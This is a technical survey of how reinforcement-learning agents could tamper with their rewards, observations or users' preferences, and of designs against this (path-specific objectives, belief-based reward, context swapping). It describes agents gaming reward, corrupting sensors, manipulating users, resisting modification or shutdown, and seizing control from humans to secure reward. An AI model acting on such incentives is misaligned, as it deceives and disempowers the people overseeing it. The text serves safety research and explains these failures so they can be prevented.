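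Feedback can also go wrong when the model has nothing to gain by steering it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". A second model then ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. When two answers differed mainly in whether they contained the word, the second model preferred the one without it 79.4% of the time. But a reward model trained on the rankings preferred answers with the word 76.9% of the time. Training the language model further on that reward raised the share of its answers containing the word from 19.4% to 100%.

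The rankings recorded which answer was better but not why, so the reward model could not separate quality from the word that came with it. This is the likelihood problem again, although nobody designed the system as a direct learner. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models built to resist such errors. Two of them kept the word to at most 59% and 67% of answers, but also prevented much of the improvement in quality. Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and the word into the experiment, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

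## When does an agent gain by corrupting its observations?

An agent with no reason to change its reward function, or the feedback that trains it, may still gain by changing what the function sees. To model this, Everitt and colleagues stop assuming that the reward function has direct access to the state of the world. It receives an observation instead, which depends on the state Sₜ and on a setting Θᴼₜ that describes how the sensors currently work:

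Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

The agent's actions can change the sensor setting, so its first action can affect the next reward in two ways:

through the world: A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂

through the sensors: A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the sensor setting because of the path through the sensors. The agent tampers with its observations if it moves that setting outside the range its designers intended.

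In the grid version of this problem, the agent sees only four squares, above it and to its right. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each time the agent visits a certain square, a false diamond appears in one of the four positions in its view, and another square adds false rocks in the same way. The false images move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The grid has one real diamond, so an agent without false diamonds earns at most 1 per step. An agent that collects four false diamonds and walks to where all four visible squares lie in the goal area earns 4 per step without having touched the real diamond.

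Scoring the future with the current reward function does not stop an agent from corrupting its observations, because the program that counts diamonds stays the same. It would help if the agent could score the future by what its current *sensors* would show, but that is harder to arrange. Anyone can run a reward function on a made-up input, but working out what a camera would show requires the state of the world, which neither the agent nor its designers can look up.

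### A picture in front of the camera

Holding a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera counts as tampering because it changes how the image responds to the features of the world that matter to the task. Everitt and colleagues loosely define this relationship in terms of interventions on those features. If somebody removes the real diamond from the goal area, the image normally changes a moment later, but with the photograph in the way it stays the same.

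The result depends on which features matter. If the task were to sort photographs, the same camera showing the same picture would be working correctly. The diagram does not show which features matter or how much the relationship may vary, so the designers have to decide both.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied an extreme case in which an agent can rewrite its observations before they arrive. They call any mechanism that allows this a *delusion box*. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can turn any observation into any other. They asked which of four idealised agents would use the box.

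| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Yes, to show itself the highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, because its own program teaches it nothing about the world outside |

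For the reinforcement-learning agent, let p be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r the average reward it can earn without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p, because it pays 1 if it works. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), because the agent might earn up to 1 in a world that has no box. The agent therefore uses the box once

p > 1/(2 − r)

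The agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 91% sure if it earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure. They present their results as arguments rather than full proofs. They also note that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting Gödel machine would use the box.

An agent that uses the same sensor as its reward function has some reason to keep the sensor accurate. On the grid, an agent with four pictures over its lens can't see where the rocks are. The diagram shows the value of a clear view as a path through the next action, O₂ → A₂ → S₃ → O₃ → R₃. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears if the agent and the reward function have separate sensors, since the agent can then corrupt the reward function's sensor and keep its own accurate. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent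 can do something similar even with a single stream of observations, because the reward is a separate part of each observation and the agent can overwrite that part and leave the rest alone.

Ring and Orseau argue that a deluded agent would not be harmless. They consider an environment that can read and rewrite the agent's program. An agent that can always show itself a reward of 1 can lose that reward only if its program is changed. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive unaltered. The deluded agent also keeps observing the world, because it needs to spot threats.

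### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function that depends only on the latest image is easy to fool. One that depends on every past action and observation is much harder to fool, because that history shows exactly what a non-random agent has done. Everitt and colleagues use this to show that a reward function without the problem exists whenever some non-random policy reliably does the task. The function rewards the agent only while it has followed that policy. On their grid, it would reward an agent that pushes the diamond into the goal area by taking one step up and one step right, and then stops. An agent that collected false diamonds instead would get no reward.

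This is of little practical use, because designers who know the right sequence of actions can program the agent to carry it out without reinforcement learning. They usually want a function that detects when a task is finished, however the agent finished it, and such a function has to infer the state of the world from observations that the agent may have corrupted. A history-based function also can't prevent its own replacement, because it can't penalise the agent once another function is in force. Designers would have to combine it with one of the methods for preventing reward function tampering.

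### Rewarding beliefs

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it sees. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then computes utility from the model's hidden variables z, weighting each possible value by its probability given the history h:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h) u(h, z)

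Because the history includes the agent's own actions, an agent that remembers taping a picture to its lens will not take the picture as evidence of a diamond. Hibbard compares this to watching a film. The viewer sees things that are not happening, but knows it is a film and doesn't change their beliefs about the real world.

His main example has an environment of three switches, s, r and v. The agent sees s and v but not r, and scores 1 each time it correctly guesses whether r is on. The switches follow a fixed rule, except that s comes out wrong 1% of the time, and r always copies the position s had one step earlier. The agent can overwrite its readings of s and v with anything it likes, but it leaves them alone, because overwriting them would not improve its guesses about r and would stop it noticing when s comes out wrong. If it did overwrite them, it could guess r correctly 99% of the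 time two steps after its last unaltered reading and about 98% of the time after four steps, and its accuracy would keep falling towards 50%.

The 1% error rate matters because if the switches followed their rule exactly, an agent that had learned the rule could predict r forever without looking. It would then have no reason to keep its readings accurate or to corrupt them.

Hibbard argues from examples, and Everitt and colleagues give general conditions. One is that the agent's beliefs must track what the designers care about. If the agent's model learns only by predicting observations, tracking the real diamonds helps it predict only if they might affect something the agent later sees. On the grid they might, because a fifth picture clears the lens and brings the real squares back into view. If the pictures were permanent, the model could lose track of the real diamonds without predicting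 any worse.

The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Hibbard imagines designers writing a description such as "John Smith is healthy", which a program matches to some part of the learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. In a neural network, a belief may be a long list of numbers whose meanings nobody chose. If the reward function misinterprets some of these lists and assigns them too much reward, the agent has a reason to seek out those beliefs. The agent would again be gaming the reward function, this time through its memory instead of the world.

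A reward function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly now may misread them later. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is present, and 10% that it is absent, as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If further training changes the agent from one format to the other, the same reward function will reward the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent, which takes future changes to its goals into account, may therefore have an incentive to protect its predictive model from change, including improvements. Everitt and colleagues prove that a TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if its current model will choose all its later actions, has no incentive to influence the model, assuming that the reward function is fixed and the predictive model has no direct effect on the world. The designers still have to work out how to read the agent's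 beliefs.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a web page about the proposal, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model of its environment. He adds that an agent without one will fail in simpler ways first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true of most errors, but an error that makes the agent overestimate its utility is worse than a random one, because the agent will favour actions that lead to it.

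### What does the agent think reward is about?

With belief-based reward, the designers specify which facts about the world matter, but an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent receives a number and has to work out what produces it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such an agent, if sufficiently capable, would end up tampering even if its designers had a perfect measure of what they wanted.

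Michael Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Two models of reward then fit everything the agent has experienced:

- the *distal* model, in which reward is the number on the box
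- the *proximal* model, in which reward is the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, past data cannot distinguish the two models. But the agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model, in which reward depends on the number on the box. From then on, the agent does best by controlling what the camera sees.

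The distal model is in effect a causal diagram that leaves out the sensor setting, so an agent that believes this model may never act on the incentive to tamper. Cohen and his co-authors give a reason to expect that a capable agent would discover the missing causal path.

Their argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen describes roughly as follows:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
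2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and recognises when information is worth having.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, some course of action would let it take control from humans.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at a game that it is possible to win.

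The first four lead to tampering, and the last two make it catastrophic. If an agent only held paper in front of the camera, people would soon switch it off. To secure its reward as reliably and for as long as possible, it would need to stop anyone from interfering, and it could always use more resources to reduce any remaining risk. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for a general audience in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

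Cohen describes cases where the assumptions fail. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and people who might interfere with it. The program would have no reason to take the second hypothesis seriously, and moving pawns would be a poor way to test it. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may also lose more reward by running a test than it could gain from the result. The argument therefore applies mainly to agents that plan far ahead and already need a detailed model of the physical world to do their work.

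One of the interviewers suggests showing the agent pieces of paper during training and marking the resulting rewards as wrong. Cohen answers that designers would have to send that mark through a physical signal, such as a button. The proximal model could then become "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button". He allows that enough such complications might make the proximal model too unwieldy for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to find out. He is less hopeful about using other AI systems to guard the camera. If they also want to secure their rewards, a more capable agent could offer to secure those rewards for them in return for their cooperation.

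A more basic objection is that trained agents may not want reward at all, as Alex Turner argues in his post *Reward is not the optimization target*. One interviewer compared training to breeding from the best of ten dogs, none of which ever learns that anyone is choosing between them. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to find out what counts as success in each game, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with whatever it observes.

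This shows that such an agent must pay attention to the score, but whether it wants to forge the score depends on what it takes the score to be evidence of. If it treats the score as evidence of what its designers want, as a direct learner does, a forged score would give it no information about that. Cohen also expects better training algorithms to discard any policy that forgoes reward, but they can do this only if they can detect that tampering would increase reward.

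He expects them to be able to. He is responding to a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success without making most of them care about it directly. Evolution works only on what has actually happened, so it has had little time to adapt human motives to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a learned model of the world could test policies on situations that have not yet occurred, including opportunities to tamper. This argument is plausible for algorithms that train on such imagined situations, but it gives less reason to expect tampering from a system whose training never included an opportunity to tamper, real or imagined.

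Cohen and his co-authors discuss several ways to avoid the problem, and their concerns about each. One is to make the agent pessimistic. Cohen describes a design that considers many models consistent with its experience and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. For a plan unlike anything the agent has tried, at least one model will probably predict low reward, so the agent sticks to familiar behaviour. Another is to shorten the period over which the agent cares about reward. Designers then need to be careful about how the period ends, because an agent that cares only about the next hour might spend it working out how to stop the clock that measures it.

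In Cohen's preferred version of a short period, the agent is sealed in a room with the person who rewards it, and the period ends before that person leaves. Events outside the room cannot affect the agent's reward before the period ends, so no path to its utility runs through the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) show in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that their agent eventually learns this, given a formal assumption that they also examine in experiments. The agent can still influence its reward through the person in the room. Cohen accepts that it might manipulate that person into rewarding false answers, and relies on the damage going no further.

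## Can an agent be trained to ignore effects that run through the measurement?

On the grid with the camera, the agent's action can raise its reward through the world or through the sensor setting. Designers want the agent to use only the path through the world. To achieve this, they can score each action only on the effects that reach the reward along approved paths. Farquhar and colleagues call this a *path-specific objective*. For the camera, the designer works out what an action would do to the real diamonds, then what the camera would show if nobody had touched the lens. Pushing the diamond into the goal area scores 1. Taping four pictures over the lens scores nothing, because the calculation leaves the pictures out.

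### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment *delicate* if it meets two conditions:

- It is *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for.
- It is *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers may have no acceptable way to rank them, and a system that set out to change them could do a lot of damage.

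A state can be subtle even when designers know what they want. They can penalize an agent for altering its implemented reward function, but the altered function may no longer apply the penalty. The law may also forbid a reward that would be easy to write, since rewarding a trading system for moving the price of an asset could amount to market manipulation. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, just as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

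Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not solve the problem, because a recommender rewarded only for clicks can still have an incentive to change its users' opinions.

For a path-specific objective to be safe, the delicate state must also be *stable*, meaning that an agent with no motive to influence it is unlikely to do harm through side effects on it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places, but which someone could fumble with at random, or even use as a mallet, without opening. They also compare it to a website that makes users type the name of a code repository before deleting it, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Their method suits systems with this kind of protection.

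### Path-specific effects

To define the objective, Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of a Markov decision process into a delicate part, Zₜ, and a robust part, Sₜ. Each part can depend on the previous action and both parts of the previous state. The reward can also depend on both parts. They then cut every arrow into the delicate state from an action or a robust state, because those arrows could carry the agent's influence. They keep the arrows that leave the delicate state, so a user's opinions, for example, can still affect clicks.

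Pearl defined *path-specific effects* in 2001. Such an effect compares a candidate action a with a default action ā, but lets the difference between them travel only along the arrows that the modeller has kept. Where the modeller has cut an arrow, the variable at its head responds as if the agent had chosen ā. For a delicate state, a designer with a complete model could compute the effect as follows:

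1. Fix the policy that the agent expects to follow at later steps, and draw values for all the background factors.
2. Simulate the default action ā, and record the delicate state at every later step. Call this record Z_ā.
3. Simulate the candidate action a with the same background factors, but set the delicate state at each step to its recorded value.
4. Add up the rewards from the simulation of a. Call the total U(a, Z_ā).

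The path-specific effect of a is then

U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā)

The subtracted term, the ordinary utility of the default action, is the same for every candidate action, so an agent that maximises the path-specific effect chooses the same action as one that maximises U(a, Z_ā). After the cuts, no directed path leads from the action to the delicate state, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that state.

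In the clicks example, which has a single step, this is the natural direct effect. With neutral posts as the default, the user's opinions stay moderate in the calculation, so neutral posts earn 5 clicks and polarising posts earn 4. The agent therefore shows neutral posts, although polarising posts would really have earned 7.

A path-specific objective is calculated using the user's default opinions, whatever happens to the real ones. Unlike an impact measure, it therefore gives the agent no reason to keep the user's opinions as they are.

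### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it takes the long path, it arrives late and earns little reward. The short path runs beside a river, and a person is standing on it whom the agent can push into the water.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
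| Long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person goes into the river, reward 0 | Reward 0 |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. Suppose the designers instead use a path-specific objective, with the person's position as the delicate state and "on the path" as its default value. The agent then evaluates its plans as if the person stays on the path even after a barge, which means the short path is still blocked. It takes the long path and scores 1. The reward leaves out something the designers care about, so the lower score doesn't mean the agent has failed. If they could add a penalty of 11 for barging, the standard agent's plan would score 10 − 11 = −1, and the long path would score higher.

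Barging and then taking the long path would also score 1 in the calculation, so the agent strictly prefers to leave the person alone only if delay lowers its score, as it should when ice cream is melting. Otherwise, the agent would be indifferent between barging and leaving the person alone.

If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. At its next decision it holds the person's position fixed at the current value, "in the river", so the short path scores 10. The objective excludes the effect of the agent's own choice on the person's position, but it still depends on where the person is. Farquhar and colleagues also consider an agent that acts at random 10% of the time and so sometimes barges by mistake. It takes the short path after such a mistake, and its average reward is 1.43. With the penalty of 11 included, the average is 0.9, which is still better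 than if it took the long path after every mistake. They say this flexibility is often what designers want. A drawback in this example is that the agent would get no credit for pulling the person out.

### Choosing the default

Designers have to decide what value the delicate state takes in the calculation. Farquhar and colleagues describe three options.

| Default | How designers set the delicate state | When it works |
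|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | They simulate how it would develop if a policy they trust chose the actions | They can simulate the whole system |
| Rule for natural change | They predict each value from the previous state | They know how the state usually changes |
| Frozen value | They keep its current value | It would change little anyway |

They consider the trusted policy the most principled option and see the other two as approximations to it. Suppose the person usually moves on after a minute. With a frozen value, the agent calculates as if the person never moves, so it takes the long path. A good rule for natural change would let it wait for the person to move and then take the short path without touching anyone.

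However designers set the default value, the agent's action must not influence it, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back. If the delicate state changes as it actually would under the agent's policy, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Such influence can also enter through the training data. Everitt and colleagues warn that when a recommender is rewarded for clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user's preferences, the model must predict what the *original* user would click. If the model is trained on people who have already read earlier posts, its predictions will include the effect of those posts on their opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts that users saw individually. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post agreed that using one post per user would work, but pointed out that it severely limits the training data and may make recommendations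 much worse.

A bad default can preserve the behaviour that designers want to prevent. In the version of the clicks example where users with extreme opinions give 7 clicks to polarising posts and 2 to neutral ones, the result depends on which posts are the default. If the default is neutral posts, the agent compares 5 clicks for neutral posts with 4 for polarising ones, and shows neutral posts. If the default is polarising posts, it compares 2 with 7 and shows polarising posts. The agent has no incentive to control opinion in either case, but the second default makes it treat every user as already extreme.

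Using the agent's own policy as the default causes a different problem. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised Chris Olah's idea of an agent that maximises its reward signal while ignoring any effect through the source code that determines the signal. In Taylor's version, the ignored variable takes the distribution it would have under the agent's own policy. A policy is optimal if no other would score higher with that distribution held fixed. Taylor shows that an optimal policy always exists if the agent can randomise, though it can be strange. In one example, the ignored variable is whether anyone presses a shutdown button.

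| Action | Does the button get pressed? | Utility if it is not pressed | Utility if it is pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

The only optimal policy is to choose randomly, with equal probability, between making 10 paperclips and shutting down. Each action then scores 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it. If the agent always makes paperclips, someone always presses the button, and the agent would then do better to shut down. If it always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it would do better to make paperclips.

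The agent leaves the button alone, as intended. But its real utility is 0 however the coin lands, because it makes paperclips exactly when someone will press the button and shuts down exactly when nobody will. A default that does not depend on the agent's current policy avoids this. If the calculation assumes that nobody presses the button, the agent makes 10 paperclips and has no reason to destroy the button, and someone presses it. Farquhar and colleagues require such a default because the usual guarantees that learning will converge do not apply without one.

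### Earlier designs as special cases

Several designs against reward tampering fit this pattern, although their inventors did not describe them this way.

| Design | Delicate state | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Implemented reward function | Frozen at its present setting |
| Counterfactual reward function | Implemented reward function | What it would be under a safe policy |
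| Frozen preference model | User's preferences | Frozen at their original value |

Farquhar and colleagues also include decoupled approval, which rewards the agent for a different action from the one it takes.

Current-reward-function optimisation computes every future reward with today's reward function. A path-specific objective also uses today's function everywhere else in the calculation, including when the agent predicts its own later actions. This removes the path that gives a TI-considering agent its reason to avoid the user (A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃), so the result is the TI-ignoring version of the design.

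The same step means that the reward function does not have to be private. In the calculation, other agents that can read the function respond to its default version, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting the function to win their cooperation. However, the designer has to predict how the other agents would respond.

Everitt and colleagues had already noticed that most of their designs keep a sensitive variable out of the agent's objective in one of two ways. The agent can use the variable's current version, which leads to time-inconsistency, or it can use a hidden variable that it cannot influence, which is harder to specify and takes more computation. Designers who use a path-specific objective face much the same choice between a frozen default and a trusted policy. Farquhar and colleagues add that each of the earlier proposals is safe only if the part of the world it protects is stable,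 a condition those proposals had not acknowledged.

The same approach applies to observation tampering if the designer treats the sensor setting as delicate. But the calculation then requires the true positions of the diamonds, which the agent cannot observe. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers can still compute the objective if they know the hidden state, as they would in a simulator. Designers who know where the diamonds are could often reward the agent for them directly, so the objective seems most useful when their only reward function works on images.

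### What experiments cannot reveal

Outside a simulator, designers have to estimate path-specific effects from data. Experiments are enough only for effects over a single step. Farquhar and colleagues apply a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, under which experiments cannot determine the effect if the action influences a variable that affects the outcome along both a kept path and a cut one. The robust state S₂ is such a variable, because its influence on reward counts through S₃ but not through Z₃. The calculation therefore requires the values S₂ would take under both the candidate action and the default action, given the same background factors.

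Suppose that S₂ records whether a user stays on a site for the evening, which affects both how much they click and what they come to believe. In an experiment, 60% of users stay after the candidate posts and 50% stay after the default posts. The objective combines the clicks of people who stay after the candidate posts with the opinions those same people would have formed after the default posts, so calculating it requires the share of users who would stay in both cases. That share could be anything from 10% to 50%, and no experiment can determine it, because each user gets only one of the two sets of posts.

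In a simulator, designers can run both actions with the same random numbers. Elsewhere they need further assumptions, though milder ones would sometimes be enough to bound the effect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all their approximations remove the control incentive even when the estimate is inaccurate, because none lets the action influence the default value. An inaccurate estimate can still lead the agent to choose badly, as the bad default did in the clicks example.

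Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, show how designers might estimate the default from existing logs of what recommenders showed and what users chose. They use these logs to predict how preferences would develop under a recommender that has not been deployed. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so they assume a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The assumed rule turns that distribution into predicted choices, and they train the network to match these to the real choices. To simulate a new recommender, they add each simulated choice to the history and repeat. They also rely on logs from varied recommenders, so that the network can handle histories that were not in its training data.

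The test used 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. The network predicted preferences almost as well as a method given the exact rules for how the simulated users changed, and still did well when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong. The stand-in for natural change was the preferences users would develop if a recommender showed them items at random.

They then trained a recommender to choose items that users would value by three standards at once: their actual preferences at the time, their initial preferences and their natural preferences. The table gives the total value of the chosen items by each standard.

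| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises actual value one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises actual value over the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises all three over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender drove its users towards one kind of content, and they would have valued its choices at about zero or less if their preferences had not changed. The combined objective prevented most of this but reduced actual value somewhat. It worked nearly as well when the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users.

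This method penalizes changes to preferences, but it is not a path-specific objective. The recommender is still rewarded for satisfying altered preferences, so it still has an incentive to alter them, though the other two terms outweigh it. The method also predicts preferences under one recommender at a time, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of the same users would stay in both halves of the experiment above. It does give designers a practical way to estimate a default. Carroll and colleagues caution that real users' preferences probably change in more complex ways than those of their simulated users, and that a good choice rule will be hard to design.

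### When the influence remains

An agent with no incentive to influence a delicate state can still influence it. In the version of the clicks example where polarising posts earn 6 clicks from a moderate user, the path-specific agent still shows these posts, and its users' opinions become extreme. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case in which the content that most interests a user, given their present views, would also radicalise them.

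One example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but stability is harder to prove. By definition, a manipulable state is unstable under some possible behaviour, so whether it is stable in practice depends on which behaviours the agent ends up with. Farquhar and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political beliefs.

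The argument is stronger for the reward function than for people's beliefs and preferences. An agent that pushes diamonds around is unlikely to rewrite a program on another computer by accident. Competing pressures on a person's beliefs may partly cancel out, but a recommender can push the same person in the same direction every day. In Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender, users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. The one-step recommender in Carroll and colleagues' experiment had nothing to gain from later preferences, yet it shifted users' preferences in the same direction as the long-term one, though less far. A designer worried about such cases also needs to check for an impact incentive.

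### Deciding which influence to block

The designer must also choose which parts of the world are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their recommender, they treat users' preferences as delicate but let the system build loyalty by giving good service. Another designer might object that loyalty can turn into compulsive use. The designer must also divide the world into variables when the right division is unclear, and find a way to observe states such as beliefs.

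If the designer marks too little as delicate, some tampering still increases the agent's reward. For example, an objective that protects the reward program but not the camera still rewards the agent for taping pictures over the lens. The objective also does not prevent gaming along the paths that the designer has approved.

If the designer marks too much, the agent loses useful kinds of influence. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games between a signaller and a target. In one, a war game, the signaller is strong 90% of the time and must either defend or retreat. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak opponent. The signaller earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for retreating when weak or defending when strong. Without a safeguard,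 it always defends, and the target mistakes a weak signaller for a strong one. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the path from the signaller's choice to the target's, the signaller learned to retreat when weak.

In the other game, the target bets on a number that only the signaller can see. The signaller usually earns utility when the bet is right, but 10% of the time it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. The signaller can earn utility only by influencing the target, so it learned nothing when that path was removed. An agent trained this way could not learn to teach or persuade anyone, even honestly.

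Sahbane and colleagues preferred *shielding*, which checks each new policy for deception and rejects it if it deceives the target. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. But it requires a safe initial policy and a test for deception, and their test tried every possible situation, which would be difficult outside small games. A path-specific objective needs no such test, which is its main advantage when designers cannot describe harmful influence.

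*MONA* avoids having to choose which state is delicate by removing the agent's incentive to control any later state. But the agent then learns only long-term strategies whose value its overseer can foresee. It would probably never learn a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which baffled expert players before they recognised it as brilliant.

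## Do these designs prevent tampering when agents are trained with them?

A causal influence diagram shows what an agent could gain under a given objective, but training can favour behaviour that the objective does not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a game that an agent plays against its past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and the previous one.

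| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Krueger and colleagues set their agents to maximise only the immediate reward in a task where defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next reward by 1. The next reward is not a utility node in such an agent's diagram, so the agent has no incentive to influence it and should defect. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected.

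The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, a method for tuning learning algorithms that trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although nobody had changed the reward function or asked them to plan ahead. An agent that had cooperated one step earlier was earning more when the method compared it with the others, so the method was more likely to copy it.

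This can happen even without an outer loop. In three out of five runs, a Q-learning agent that valued only immediate reward still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Such an agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly gets a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting. It can then credit its current action with a reward that its previous action produced.

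Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as if it were absent, and *revealed* if training leads the learner to act on it. Their remedy, *context swapping*, runs as many copies of the game as there are agents and moves every agent to a different copy at each step. An agent that cooperates then raises the next agent's reward instead of its own. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It worked less well in small populations with frequent comparisons. Ten agents compared at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

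### A recommender that changes its users

The same paper describes a simulated news recommender. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article makes that type of user more interested in similar ones. Users become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they dislike it. A recommender can therefore predict clicks better by learning what users like or by making its audience more predictable. Each recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the next click, so its own objective gives it no incentive to change users.

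Krueger and colleagues ran the simulation with and without population-based training, in which an outer loop compared 20 recommenders every 10 steps. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Greater accuracy alone could explain some of this, since an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like. At equal accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop changed users more than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. It seems only fairly accurate recommenders could exploit the opportunity to change users.

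Context swapping did not work well here. Farquhar and colleagues, who returned to this simulation in 2022, give two reasons. Each recommender eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also diverge over time, so a recommender's new copy does not match the situation in which it made its last decision.

Farquhar and colleagues used the simulation to test path-specific objectives, with users' preferences as the delicate state. Each run had 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 recommenders, and lasted 2,000 steps. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, which fix the chance events in a run. They changed only the score that the outer loop used to decide which recommenders to copy. They computed this score using all three kinds of default for users' preferences: the frozen starting value, a trusted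 policy that shows random articles, and a rule for natural change that makes each user's favourite type of article slightly more appealing at every step.

All three defaults slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the one based on random articles did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty to the service, which the objective did not protect, changed as much as before.

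With context swapping, users' preferences drifted less at first but more by the end. Swapping slowed the recommenders' learning early on but eventually made them more accurate, and in this simulation accurate recommendations strengthen existing tastes. Even random recommendations caused some drift, so a path-specific objective could remove only the extra drift that came from selecting recommenders for their influence on users.

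### Rewards stored in movable blocks

In most simulations, the agent's actions can't affect the channel that delivers its reward, so researchers can't use these simulations to test whether the agent would tamper with that channel. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduces a 3D world without such a protected channel. Each reward is stored as the difference in position between two blocks, and the agent reads that difference to learn its reward. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving the "offset" block corrupts the next reading, while moving the "base" block corrupts every later one.

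In the main task, the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The large apple lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor.

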